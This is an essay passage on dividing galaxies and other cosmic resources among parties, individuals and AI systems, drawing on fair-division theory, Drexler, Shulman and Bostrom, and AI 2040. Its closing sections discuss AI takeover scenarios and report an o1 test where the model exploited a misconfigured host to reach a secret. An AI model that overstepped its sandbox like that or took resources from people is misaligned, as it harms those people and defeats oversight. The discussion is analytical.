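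Parties can still disagree over percentages, because a larger share for one means a smaller share for the others. In the late 2000s mackerel spread into the waters around Iceland and the Faroe Islands, and the countries fishing the north-east Atlantic stock could no longer agree how to split it. For years they set separate quotas that together exceeded the catch scientists advised. Fixed percentages would have spared the Colorado states a fight over the missing water, but a party whose circumstances had changed could still have demanded a larger percentage.

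### Choosing a unit

Fish and water are convenient to divide because one tonne or acre-foot is much like another. The smallest galaxies, however, have a few thousand stars and the largest have trillions, so if each person received one galaxy, some could get hundreds of millions of times as many stars as others. Galaxies are simple to count, and anyone with a good telescope can check the result, but the number of galaxies a person owns is a poor measure of their wealth.

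Dividing galaxies by mass would count their dark matter, which makes up most of the mass but may never be of any use. Dividing them by starlight would suit owners who plan to live around stars, but it would undervalue a galaxy whose large black hole could be a better source of energy. How much energy is usable depends on technology, so a division by usable energy can be equal when the parties sign it and very unequal after a new invention.

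Colonists need more than energy. Hanson lists mass, energy, negentropy and information as separate resources. Negentropy is roughly the order that a system can still use up before it runs down. A galaxy may be rich in one of these resources and poor in another.

The value of a share also depends on where the galaxy is and when its owner arrives. A star like the Sun lasts only about 10 billion years, less time than it takes to reach most galaxies. The owner of a distant galaxy will therefore find many of today's bright stars dead and will depend on small, dim ones. Unlike the owner of an isolated galaxy, the owner of one in a crowded cluster has a thousand potential trading partners, any of whom might also attack.

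Friedman points out that even within a single solar system, owning a volume of space makes little sense, because everything in it moves and there is plenty of room. Around a star surrounded by solar collectors, solid angle matters instead, meaning the portion of the star's output that a collector can catch. If property were defined by solid angle, someone who put a collector between yours and the star would be taking your property without touching your collector.

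In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann call defining an equal share of space a hard and unsolved problem. They cite Tracy Harms's 1989 conference paper, *Dividing the Cosmic Pie*, for the point that whether a share is equal depends on how each person values it, and that these valuations can differ greatly.

One way round the problem is to give each party an equal share of every galaxy. With 100 parties owning 1 per cent each, nobody would need to decide whether a small nearby galaxy was worth as much as a large distant one. But every party would have 99 neighbours in every galaxy, and the expansion of space will never separate parties within the same galaxy.

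Pooled ownership would avoid some of those borders. Peterson and colleagues suggest Poland's move from communism to a market economy as a model. The government kept some shares in state enterprises, gave some to employees and put the rest into competing investment funds. Vouchers in those funds went to 27 million people. A person could likewise own part of a fund that held a mixture of galaxies. The fund's managers would control the galaxies, and the person would depend on them to pay out.

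### Two owners and four galaxies

Suppose two parties, A and B, must divide four whole galaxies. A wants to run as much computation as possible, so it values each galaxy by its usable energy. B wants to found a separate society in each galaxy and cares only a little about size. Each party has 100 points to distribute among the galaxies.

| Galaxy | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, a giant | 70 | 28 |
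| 2, medium-sized | 15 | 25 |
| 3, small | 10 | 24 |
| 4, smaller still | 5 | 23 |

A division is envy-free if neither party would rather have the other's share. Giving galaxy 1 to A and the other three to B is envy-free, since A gets 70 of its 100 points and B gets 72.

Giving A and B two galaxies each always leaves one of them envious. There are six ways to do it. In three of them, B gets the giant and one other galaxy. B then has between 51 and 53 points and A has between 15 and 25, so A envies B, and both are worse off than under the uneven division. In the other three, A gets the giant and one other galaxy, and B has at most 49 points and prefers A's share. The only envy-free division of these four galaxies gives A the giant and B the other three.

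Weighing by energy does not guarantee a good result either. The most even split of whole galaxies by energy gives one party the giant and the other party the remaining three. If B received the giant, it would have only 28 points and A only 30.

With cut-and-choose, one party sorts the galaxies into two piles and the other picks. If A sorts, the most even piles it can make by its own values are the giant and everything else. B takes the three smaller galaxies, and both are content. But if B sorts and knows nothing of A's aims, it will put galaxies 1 and 4 in one pile and galaxies 2 and 3 in the other, piles it values at 51 and 49. A takes the pile with the giant, leaving B slightly envious. The result depends on who cuts and what the cutter knows. If the parties could cut a galaxy into pieces, B could make two piles it valued equally, and neither party would envy the other, though they might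 still not reach the division that suits both best.

An auction with equal budgets could find that division without a cutter. Each party gets 100 tokens that can only buy galaxies, and the auctioneer raises the price of anything both want. At prices of 100 for the giant and 34, 33 and 33 for the others, A buys the giant and B buys the rest. Neither envies the other, because each could have afforded the other's purchases. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the same idea in a thought experiment about shipwrecked people who bid for an island's resources with equal numbers of clamshells. If the objects cannot be split, prices that work do not always exist, since two parties with equal budgets may both want the same galaxy above everything else. An auction also favours whoever knows most about the galaxies.

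A lottery can break such ties without anyone having to reveal, or even know, what a galaxy is worth to them. But it gives everyone the same chance at unequal prizes. A party with logarithmic utility that was equally likely to draw 10 units or 1,000 would value the ticket at only 100 units, though the average prize is 505. Drawing billions of individual stars for each person would make the results more equal, but it would scatter everyone's property across the reachable universe.

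Trade can repair a bad division. If A starts with galaxies 2 and 3 and B with 1 and 4, A can swap both of its galaxies for the giant. This produces the envy-free result and raises A from 25 points to 70 and B from 51 to 72. Peterson and colleagues rely on a similar argument, the Coase theorem, which holds that if ownership is clear and bargaining costs nothing, trade will lead to an efficient outcome whoever owns the property at first. But an offer between distant galaxies could take billions of years to arrive, so the parties would do better to trade their claims while they are still on Earth, before the probes leave.

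### More than two parties

Cut-and-choose becomes much harder with more people. Discover's *Dividing the Spoils* describes an envy-free procedure for any number of parties, which the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor devised in the 1990s. The procedure always finishes, but nobody could say in advance how many steps it would take, because that depended on the parties' preferences as well as their number.

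Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie removed that uncertainty in 2016. Their procedure divides anything that can be cut into pieces among $n$ parties, using questions such as "how much is this piece worth to you?", and it never needs more than roughly this number of them:

$$n^{n^{n^{n^{n^{n}}}}}$$

For three parties, the top four levels of that tower alone equal a number with more than 3 trillion digits. The bound is a worst case, and a simpler method gives three people an envy-free division with at most five cuts. But nobody could run Aziz and Mackenzie's procedure for the population of the Earth. Taking turns to choose whole galaxies would be far simpler. When parties value each galaxy independently of the others, turn-taking ensures that any envy one party feels toward another would disappear if one galaxy were removed from the other party's share.

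All these methods assume that each party cares only about its own share. In the example, A gets 70 per cent of the energy, and B is content because it wanted something else. But if the galaxies lie in the same cluster, B has a neighbour with more than twice its energy, which might one day attack. An envy-free division can therefore leave one side too weak to defend its share. B might reasonably insist on a more equal division of energy, even though it has little other use for the extra.

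The parties could reduce that danger by giving each whole groups of galaxies, which the expansion of space would eventually put out of one another's reach. This would be easy for two parties or for 193 states, but it would not work for individuals. If an average group had 55 galaxies, like the Local Group, the reachable universe would contain about 360 million groups, so about 23 people would have to share each one.

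## Equal shares for every living person

Drexler proposed dividing space among individuals three decades before he wrote about Paretotopia. In the notes to *Engines of Creation* (1986), his book about machines that build things atom by atom, he suggested that humanity choose an "Inheritance Day". Everyone alive on that day would receive an equal share of all the unowned resources in space, and the distribution would never be repeated. Owners would hold their shares permanently and could sell them, give them away or leave them to their children.

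### Inheritance Day

The cryptographer Finney (2001) quotes the note at length in *Re: Land rights*. Drexler starts from the fact that exponential growth has to end, then considers homesteading, in which people come to own things by working on them. Under that rule, someone with a suitable self-copying machine could release it in space and claim every object it reached. Drexler (2006) later decided in *Engines of Creation 2.0* that factories do not need tiny self-copying machines. Probes that settle the stars would have to copy themselves, though, so his worry about homesteading still applies.

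He also rejects repeatedly redistributing everything to keep shares equal, because that would give the universe to whichever group had the most children. Suppose 1 per cent of today's 8.3 billion people doubled their numbers every 25 years while the rest of the population stayed constant. After about 330 years, that group would hold 99 per cent of the shares. If everyone doubled at that rate, each person's share would shrink from 120 billion stars to one in a little over 900 years.

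If resources are distributed only once, a family that grows must divide its own shares among more people. Drexler thinks this will reward "the frugal rather than the profligate". That is fair to parents, but children don't choose how many siblings they have.

Drexler expected people to settle on equal division because it is a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that people converge on because it stands out. They would also need to agree on a date for the division, and Drexler proposed 12 April 2011, the fiftieth anniversary of Yuri Gagarin's flight and the thirtieth of the first space shuttle's. But other principles stand out too. Diplomats are used to treating states as equals, so they might favor equal shares for each state, while rich people are used to keeping what they have and might favor a division that preserves their advantage.

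The day passed without an agreement. Lewis (2009), a biochemist who called this his favourite proposal, had already judged the date "far too imminent". He expected serious discussion to begin only when people agreed that self-copying nanotechnology was very likely to arrive soon. If he is right, by the time everyone takes the technology seriously, they may also know who will control it, and that party would then have lost its best reason to share.

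Drexler believed he had some legal support, because a treaty had declared space "the common heritage of all mankind". That idea comes from the Moon Agreement, which few countries have ratified and which covers only the solar system.

### Why people might need a share

Drexler wanted to avoid a scramble for space, but when Peterson and colleagues revived the proposal in 2017, they were concerned with how people would live once AI could do all their work better. In their view, civilisation serves people who have labour or capital to offer in exchange. Machines have already taken over much physical work, and AI that surpasses people at every intellectual task would leave human skills with little or no market value. It would also make the economy grow extremely fast, so capital would earn extraordinary returns. Many people own no capital, and the distribution would give them some.

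Supporters of equal shares would draw them from unowned space so that nobody has to give anything up. They also argue that homesteading wastes effort. Suppose an asteroid is worth 100 units to whoever claims it, and ten companies have equal chances of getting there first. Each company can rationally spend up to 10 units on the race, so together they may spend the asteroid's entire value on deciding who owns it. If ownership were clear from the start, they could spend those 100 units on something useful.

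People would need money in the decades when their wages disappeared, but a distant galaxy may yield nothing for billions of years. A share would help them in time only if they could sell it or borrow against it, or if it included something nearby. An equal share of the Sun's output would be enough. It comes to about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ watts per person, thousands of times as much power as all of humanity uses today, and an owner could rent it out as soon as somebody had built the collectors. The argument about income therefore depends mostly on the solar system, while the galaxies matter for what people, or their descendants, can do much later.

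Peterson and colleagues also warn against delay, quoting the investor Jaan Tallinn's remark that humanity's political quarrels "cost us 50 galaxies per second". That figure can't be right for the reachable universe, because at that rate it would be empty in about 13 years. Ord puts the loss at three galaxies a year.

### What trade can fix

Peterson and colleagues use the Coase theorem to argue that a clumsy original division would not matter, as long as people can trade. Suppose Ana owns a star worth 10 units to her and 30 to Ben. Both gain from a sale at any price between 10 and 30. If Ben had owned the star from the start, he would have kept it. Either way, Ben ends up using the star, which is the efficient result.

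But Ana is richer if she was the first owner, because Ben has to pay her. The theorem covers only who will use the star, so it can't settle who deserves the money. It supports giving every galaxy to one person as much as it supports giving everyone an equal share, or, as Finney puts it, "you might as well have the Pope divide everything up". The case for equal shares has to come from fairness or from people's need for capital.

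Peterson and colleagues set aside the difficulty of bargaining, which would be serious here. If probes averaged a tenth of light speed, about 400 people would share each galaxy. Somebody who wanted to use a whole galaxy for one project would need all 400 to agree. Even if each owner were 99 per cent likely to accept a reasonable offer, the chance that all of them would is less than 2 per cent, and each would have a reason to hold out for a better offer. Dividing the galaxy into 400 separate estates would remove the need for unanimity, except for projects that required the whole galaxy.

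Finney raises a different problem, that an owner on Earth cannot notice trespassers or deal with them. Homesteading may be wasteful, but homesteaders can do both because they live on the property. He imagines settlers turning asteroids into fortresses and leaving the deeds on Earth as "so much worthless paper".

Peterson and colleagues propose giving each person some resources immediately, with the right to trade them, and putting the rest in a trust that releases it gradually. They compare the recipients to children whose wealthy parents leave money in a trust until they are old enough to handle it, since few people have managed much capital and nobody has managed a galaxy. If the trust released a fiftieth of the share every year, someone who foolishly sold every instalment on arrival would still have half left after 25 years. By then people would also have seen what the shares were selling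 for. The drawback is that the trustees would control nearly all the resources for a long time.

### If the galaxies follow wealth

Equal shares would differ sharply from what might otherwise happen. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describe a default in which ownership of the future goes to the people who hold the most investment wealth when machines replace labour, and to their heirs.

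Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. They think he was probably wrong about the past. As long as machines need workers, a growing supply of capital makes workers relatively scarce and raises their wages, which limits the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If machines can do without workers, this limit disappears. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and both earn 10 per cent a year, but one reinvests nine-tenths of its income and the other only half. After 200 years, the first family will be about 1,800 times as rich as the second.

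Trammell and Patel's prediction holds only if AI and robots replace human labour almost completely, property rights survive the transition, and governments do not tax away the largest fortunes. Wars, revolutions and spendthrift heirs, which have broken up fortunes in the past, must also become rarer. They see this outcome as a danger and recommend a steep worldwide tax on capital.

*On owning galaxies* disputes the condition about property. It calls the idea that people will exchange AI company shares for galaxies a failure of imagination, because property rights might well not survive an event on that scale. The objection applies equally to Inheritance Day, since its recipients would hold only property rights.

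Today the richest tenth of people own about three-quarters of the world's wealth and the poorest half own about 2 per cent. If 20 billion galaxies went to people in proportion to their present wealth, the averages would look like this:

| Group | Equal shares | Shares in proportion to wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Richest tenth | 2.4 galaxies each | 18 galaxies each |
| Middle 40% | 2.4 galaxies each | 1.4 galaxies each |
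| Poorest half | 2.4 galaxies each | 1 galaxy for every 10 people |

On average, someone in the poorest half would still own about 5 billion stars. But many people have no wealth, or only debts, and would get nothing. Compounding would then widen the gaps in the table.

However, owning galaxies does not let someone make more of them, the way owning factories does. If everyone starts with an equal part of this fixed stock and never sells any of it, the shares stay equal however rich some owners become in other ways. A fortune that doubles every few years threatens that equality only if its owner can use it to buy other people's claims.

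### The auction in AI 2040

The most detailed recent plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, allows this. Published in July 2026 by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors, it describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast of what governments will do. It discusses space in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance, both filed under "speculative analysis".

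Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the authors took this material out of the main scenario because they feared that discussing "what type of auction you use to determine who gets how many galaxies" would put off policymakers in Washington. In the scenario, superintelligent advisers work out the details with human governments.

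The epilogue distributes claims to space widely and then lets people trade them for assets on Earth. Each person's claim is worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies. People who were rich before the transition buy many of the claims, and the others form a lasting lower class, though one that is very rich by today's standards. The authors acknowledge this result. They consider a waiting period before anyone may sell, which they concede would be somewhat paternalistic. They also consider dividing the resources in several rounds. In one variant, a tenth of the resources goes to people who behaved altruistically. Every owner must follow some universal rules, such as bans on slavery and torture. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* quotes a suggestion in the supplement that each probe carry an AI enforcer to protect other people's property.

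Giving every person an equal share would also give a share to every creed. In the discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, one reader objected to handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replied that the obvious alternative was an all-out war of ideas, and that live-and-let-live agreements had worked better than religious wars. This reader also doubted that settlers would keep the same dogmas for more than a few thousand years. A third participant pointed out that a believer could instruct an obedient AI to keep a community faithful. Once one group had done so, others might copy it to prove their loyalty. Gradual change is therefore a less safe assumption than it is for human societies. But another rule for choosing recipients would not necessarily be better, since someone would have to decide which beliefs disqualified a person,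 and every group would fight to control that decision.

### Whether owners may sell

Critics of the epilogue argue that a right to sell would make inequality permanent. Their main point is that people soon tire of bigger houses but could keep using extra resources to live longer. If each year of life needs a fixed amount of energy, someone with 1,000 galaxies can live 1,000 times as long as someone with one. People who expected such a future would also have good reason to grab whatever they could before the transition, including by fighting safety rules that might delay their gains.

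The argument about incentives is convincing, but the one about lifespan is weaker. At today's average power use per person, the energy that a star like the Sun gives off in its lifetime would support one person for more than 10³³ years, if it could all be stored. The owner of a single galaxy would have tens of billions of stars, and matter may decay before their energy runs out. If so, an extra 999 galaxies would not lengthen the owner's life. They would still matter a great deal to a digital person who wanted to think faster or on a much larger scale, and to anybody who wanted to create many other people.

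To keep ownership from becoming concentrated, the critics would make shares inalienable, so that owners could not transfer them at all. Owners also could not pledge a share as security for a loan or lease it for a thousand years, because either could be a disguised sale. Precedents include the law on pensions and organ donation, and the ban on selling oneself into slavery.

The obvious objection is that this forbids trades that both sides want. Someone who owns two galaxies and only wants to live comfortably could give up almost all of that share without missing it, while a buyer who wants to create as many happy lives as possible would value it enormously. The critics reply that almost every owner will find some use for a share, even if only by having machines mine it and send the products home. That answers the fear that galaxies will go unused, but the owner's use may still be far less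 valuable than the buyer's. Also, products sent home from most of the reachable universe would never arrive.

A total ban also defeats the purpose Peterson and colleagues had in mind, which was to give people capital they could trade when their labour no longer had a price. A galaxy can't serve that purpose if its owner can neither sell it nor borrow against it. Both aims can be met if people may sell most of a share but never the last part of it. If the final hundredth were inalienable, even the most reckless seller would keep more than a billion stars.

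Another reply is that mass buyouts will not happen because nobody could afford them. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader doubts that all the money on Earth could persuade more than a small minority to sell. That depends on the price. The world's assets are worth roughly $500 trillion, or about $60,000 per person. If a share of the universe also cost $60,000, buying out half of humanity would take half of the world's wealth. At $600 a share, every share on Earth would cost $5 trillion, or 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and a person living on $3 a day would receive 200 days' income for selling.

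So the outcome depends on how poor the sellers are and how well they understand what they own. The scenario in *AI 2040* is reassuring about poverty because, according to Astral Codex Ten, it includes a citizen's dividend that starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035. People with that income might still sell a galaxy because it doesn't interest them, but they would not sell it to buy food. If people received their claims before the dividend, or never received the dividend, the poor would sell early and cheaply.

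Sales could raise or lower the risk of conflict. A party with linear utility that owns 40 per cent of the stock, and would lose everything in a defeat, prefers to fight if its chance of winning is above 40 per cent. If it buys another 20 per cent, the threshold rises to 60 per cent, because it has more to lose. In that sense, a market lets the parties that most want resources get them without violence. But the purchase may also make the party stronger. In Sandberg's race between two groups, the one with more resources takes everything, so moving from 40 to 60 per cent would turn certain defeat into certain victory. Where strength depends so heavily on having the larger share, the other owners have a reason other than fairness to limit sales.

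### Vouchers in Russia

Russia tried something similar with its state companies. From October 1992, the government offered each of its roughly 148 million citizens a privatisation voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for a fee of 25 roubles. Until the vouchers expired in mid-1994, people could exchange them for company shares at auction, put them into investment funds, or sell them. Prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, wiping out most savings. The vouchers sold on the street for about $4 to $20. At auction prices, all of Russian industry, including its oil and gas, was worth less than $12 billion, or about $80 per citizen.

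Within about a decade, some two dozen private business groups accounted for more than a third of Russian industry's sales. Critics of tradable claims to space warn that the same would happen to the galaxies, and the two cases are similar. Most recipients had never owned shares and could not judge what a voucher was worth. Many needed cash at once and had to act quickly before the vouchers expired.

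But people selling their vouchers were only part of the cause. In most companies the managers and workers could buy 51 per cent of the voting shares on favourable terms, while the voucher auctions typically offered less than 30 per cent. Many of the largest fortunes grew out of a separate scheme in 1995, in which the government pledged stakes in leading companies to banks in return for loans. A bank's affiliates got 45 per cent of the oil company Yukos for $159 million, and in 1997 the whole company had a market value of about $6 billion. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented the share sales to managers and workers or the loan scheme.

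The Russian case therefore supports the trusts and the waiting period more strongly than it supports a permanent ban, because recipients would have done better with more time, more information and some other income. The case also suggests that an equal distribution can fail even if nobody sells, when insiders have a cheaper way to acquire the same assets. In space, the equivalent would be sending probes to galaxies that belonged to other people.

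### People born later

Drexler's plan would give billions of stars to each baby born on 12 April but none to the roughly 360,000 born the next day.

If people kept dying at the usual ages, inheritance would do much to correct this. Two parents with two children would leave each child the equivalent of one original share, and in a stable population the average share would never fall. Some children would inherit far more than others, as they do with every other kind of property.

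People born after the distribution can inherit shares only if the original owners die, and Astral Codex Ten predicts that medicine will have stopped ageing by the time anyone divides the galaxies. The original owners could then keep their shares indefinitely, and younger people would depend on gifts. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, with no deaths, people born after the distribution would outnumber the original owners within about 64 years. Most people alive would then have had no part in the agreement and no claim under it, which makes it a poor basis for a peace meant to last billions of years.

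The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 created a similar problem on a small scale. It transferred about 44 million acres and $962.5 million to corporations owned by Alaska Natives. Eligible people alive on 18 December 1971 could enrol as shareholders, but they could not sell their shares for 20 years. Children born after that date got nothing unless they inherited shares or received them as gifts. In 1987, before the ban on sales expired, Congress extended it indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to end it. Congress also made it easier for shareholders to issue new shares to people born after the cutoff. Several corporations have done so, diluting existing shareholders' stakes, while others have left younger people to inherit shares.

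Inalienable shares can evidently last for half a century when courts enforce the rule against selling them. The Alaskan corporations could also give shares to people excluded by the cut-off date, because the existing owners were often those people's parents and grandparents. Owners of galaxies might be as generous to their own descendants, but they would have less reason to give anything to the descendants of people who had sold theirs.

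### Copies

Drexler foresaw that people might have children to claim more shares. He proposed that if somebody found a way to multiply human birth rates by ten or more before Inheritance Day, the date would immediately move back to 12 April of the preceding year. But a ninefold increase would add about 1.2 billion claimants a year without triggering the rule.

Digital people could multiply much faster. If one copied itself every day, and all its copies did the same, they would outnumber living humans after 33 days. Backdating the distribution by a year would cancel the copies' claims, if the organisers could tell when each copy began. But anyone who expected an Inheritance Day could secretly start making copies years earlier.

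A more robust rule would treat all the copies of a person as one claimant. A million copies would split one share, so nobody could gain by copying themselves. Copies made after the distribution would also have to divide the share the person already owned. If an owner of 120 billion stars made a trillion copies, there would be about an eighth of a star for each.

This is reasonable for copies made last week. It is much less reasonable for two people who separated 50 years ago and have since had different friends, work and children. Nobody would give identical twins half a share each because they began as one embryo. But if separate lives earn separate shares, someone who plans far enough ahead can still multiply their claims. The organisers would also have to choose how many years of separate life are enough.

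The rule would not cover a new mind that its maker designed from scratch to want whatever the maker wants, because such a mind is nobody's copy. If it counts as a person, its maker has in practice obtained a second share, and a company with enough computers could obtain billions. Excluding every artificial mind would prevent this, but it would leave out beings that may have interests of their own and may soon be far more powerful than the people dividing the resources.

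## A guaranteed share for humanity beside more powerful AI

Counting artificial minds as equal claimants could leave humans with almost nothing, while excluding them would give the most powerful parties no stake in keeping the agreement. A guaranteed share for humanity would avoid both results by dividing cosmic resources between humans and AI systems first, and among individuals only afterward. Humans would keep a small fixed fraction, and AI systems would own the rest or manage it for purposes set out in the agreement. People could then split their share however they liked without reopening the division with AI systems.

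### How small the share could be

The Milky Way has 100 to 400 billion stars. If humanity kept only this galaxy, each of the 8.3 billion people alive would get between 12 and 48 stars. The AI systems would get the other 99.999999995 per cent of the reachable galaxies.

The table compares this with other possible shares. The total of 2 × 10²¹ stars comes from *If the stars were given out today*, which multiplies Ord's 20 billion galaxies by 100 billion stars per galaxy.

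| Humanity's share | Fraction of all reachable starlight | Each person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million galaxies | 1 in 10,000 | 24 million stars |
| 20 galaxies | 1 in a billion | 240 stars |
| One galaxy | 1 in 20 billion | 12 stars |
| The Sun alone | 1 in 10²⁰ | 4.6 × 10¹⁶ watts |
| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1 in 2 × 10²⁹ | 21 million watts |

Even the last row gives each person more than 10,000 times the power that the average person uses now.

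Waiting puts about three galaxies a year out of reach, so an AI system that valued all galaxies equally would lose as much by setting out four months late as by giving one galaxy to humanity. Giving up the Milky Way would be a greater loss than giving up a distant galaxy, because an expansion from Earth has to start with nearby material. But on Sandberg's figures, the contents of one solar system are enough to launch probes towards every reachable star. The AI's main sacrifice in granting the human share is therefore the solar system, which both sides would want first.

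Humanity could easily outgrow a small share. If the human population doubled every 25 years, each person's part of the Milky Way would fall below one star within 90 to 140 years. A small share also makes the division among humans matter more. *If the stars were given out today* calculates that dividing the Milky Way in proportion to wealth would give people one star for about every $4,500 they own. People with more than $1 million would average 400 stars each, while the poorest two-fifths of humanity would have about one star for every six people.

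### Shulman and Bostrom's division

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, compare three policies. The first gives all resources to humans. The second gives them all to "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people can. The third gives those minds 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being would find the third policy about 99.99 per cent as good as the second, and an ordinary human might find it at least 90 per cent as good as the first. Both would therefore benefit from trading some chance of getting everything for a better chance of the compromise.

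The 90 per cent is an informal estimate, but a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same figure. With 0.01 per cent of the reachable stars, humanity could double its power use 98 times, which is 88 per cent of the 111 doublings that all of them would allow. One galaxy would allow 77 doublings, or 69 per cent, and the Sun alone 45, or 40 per cent.

A 0.01 per cent share does not reassure people who value resources linearly, because to them it is worth only a ten-thousandth of the whole. But some of them may not care who holds the rest. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible, in any kind of mind, would lose almost nothing if the digital minds holding the rest lived well. If those minds were not conscious, nearly all the happiness that person hoped for would be lost. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, and the bargain works for people with these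 values only if that is true.

### Fairness to minds created later

Digital minds could have strong claims to resources. They might think thousands of times faster than people, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year, and they would need no food or housing. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year.

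Ordinary egalitarian policies could ruin humans if they also cover digital minds. If a government pays everyone an equal basic income and digital minds multiply fast enough, the payment must fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead spends its money where it buys the most life, it will fund digital minds first, because a year of life for one could cost less than a day for a human. Digital voters would also form a huge majority and could rewrite property law. Reserving a fraction of resources for humans in advance would keep their income out of this competition.

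Whether that is fair is a separate question. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that two minds with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They therefore test proposed rules by asking whether people would accept them among humans. If anyone could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, societies would surely limit births or make parents post a bond to cover each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, all the copies might have to share one vote. Similar limits on digital minds would therefore not single them out for being digital.

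This is a better argument for limits on numbers than for a permanent human share. If humanity held 0.01 per cent of the stock, each living person would own enough starlight to power about 5 × 10³⁰ human bodies, while a digital mind created later might have barely enough to exist, and nothing the first owners did could justify that gap.

On the other hand, abolishing the human share would hardly help any particular digital mind. Dividing it proportionally among the holders of the other 99.99 per cent would raise each one's income by 0.01 per cent. A destitute digital mind has a far stronger complaint against whoever created it without providing for it, and a bond like the one for parents would meet that complaint. The human share looks worse if we count the additional minds it could have supported, so the disagreement is largely about whether minds that never exist can have a grievance. Few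 people are entirely indifferent to those who do not exist yet. Shulman and Bostrom observe that strict indifference would give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that the paper it responds to fails to distinguish two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. Each one might gain more from resources than a person does, or there might be more of them. An agreement to limit copying, signed before the copies exist, would restrain claims based on numbers, but not the claim of a single enormous mind that could benefit more from a galaxy than all of humanity could.

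Creators could also design new minds to approve of the human share. Shulman and Bostrom think the arrangement might stay stable if a large majority of the population were contented digital minds that wanted to preserve it and to pass that wish on to their successors. They recognise that this resembles engineering children to agree with their parents. But digital minds have no natural default preferences, so programmers have to choose some, and they might be able to add this one without causing the inner conflict that a human would suffer. That may excuse the engineering, but the resulting consent would not be evidence that the arrangement is fair, because the people who benefit from the consent would have created it.

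### A small cost is still a cost

If nobody can reliably design such preferences, the human share needs some other protection. People often suggest that the share would be safe because it is small, since a superintelligence with billions of galaxies would lose little by leaving one to humans. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues against a more modest version of this idea, that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

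Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky. An AI system that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, would lose the same fraction by giving away $77. But nobody can count on getting $77 from Arnault just because he can afford it, and humanity can't count on an AI system leaving the gap just because the loss would be small.

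Yudkowsky adds that the bodies of 8 billion people run on about 800 billion watts, a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. People's survival would therefore depend on whether an AI system cared about them, even if the solar system were much smaller or much larger.

Trade does not solve the problem either. By the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours for the same meals and Sylvania 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. Suppose a person's work is worth 5 units a day to an AI system, while the land and sunlight that keep the person alive would yield 8 if the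 AI used them itself. The AI might gain by trading with that person, but it would gain more by taking the land and sunlight.

Yudkowsky also expects developers to build persistent AI systems rather than easygoing ones, because training on hard problems rewards persistence and persistent systems earn more. In a 2024 test, OpenAI's o1 was assigned to break into a server, but the server had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured host machine, and used it to start a new copy of the server that printed the secret the model was looking for. This is good evidence of persistence on an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that such a system would want every star.

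### Whether slight concern would be enough

Readers discussing Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. That is 0.06 per cent of his fortune, more than a million times the fraction at stake for the Earth. Yudkowsky replied that wealthy people fund causes they care about. Arnault could pay for only about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, far fewer than the number of possible ways to spend $77.

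Humanity might be more likely than most causes to receive a share, because it created the AI systems and would be asking only to keep something it already had. But another reader noted that every earlier generation of AI could make a similar appeal. If the hundredth model gave its human ancestors a planet, the previous 99 models might have a claim to planets too.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers what would happen to people if AI systems seized power against their developers' intentions. He estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce their eventual resources by well under a billionth. Keeping people only as digital copies might reduce those resources by a trillionth.

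Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AI systems would have at least a slight motive to spare people. Training might leave them with some concern for humans, or they might expect other powerful beings, such as aliens, to reward them for it. Greenblatt also estimates a one in five chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal, rival AI systems might be racing and unable to coordinate, or the AI might never act on such a minor aim. That leaves a chance of roughly 70 per cent that slight motives exist and suffice. A takeover could also kill people in other ways, such as through violence while it was under way. Overall, Greenblatt expects that a takeover would kill about half of everyone alive, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction.

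These figures are guesses, and people who reason similarly reach very different ones. One reader put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He argues that people would fight back, so AI systems could hardly kill them accidentally while building factories unless the systems had first disempowered everyone almost instantly.

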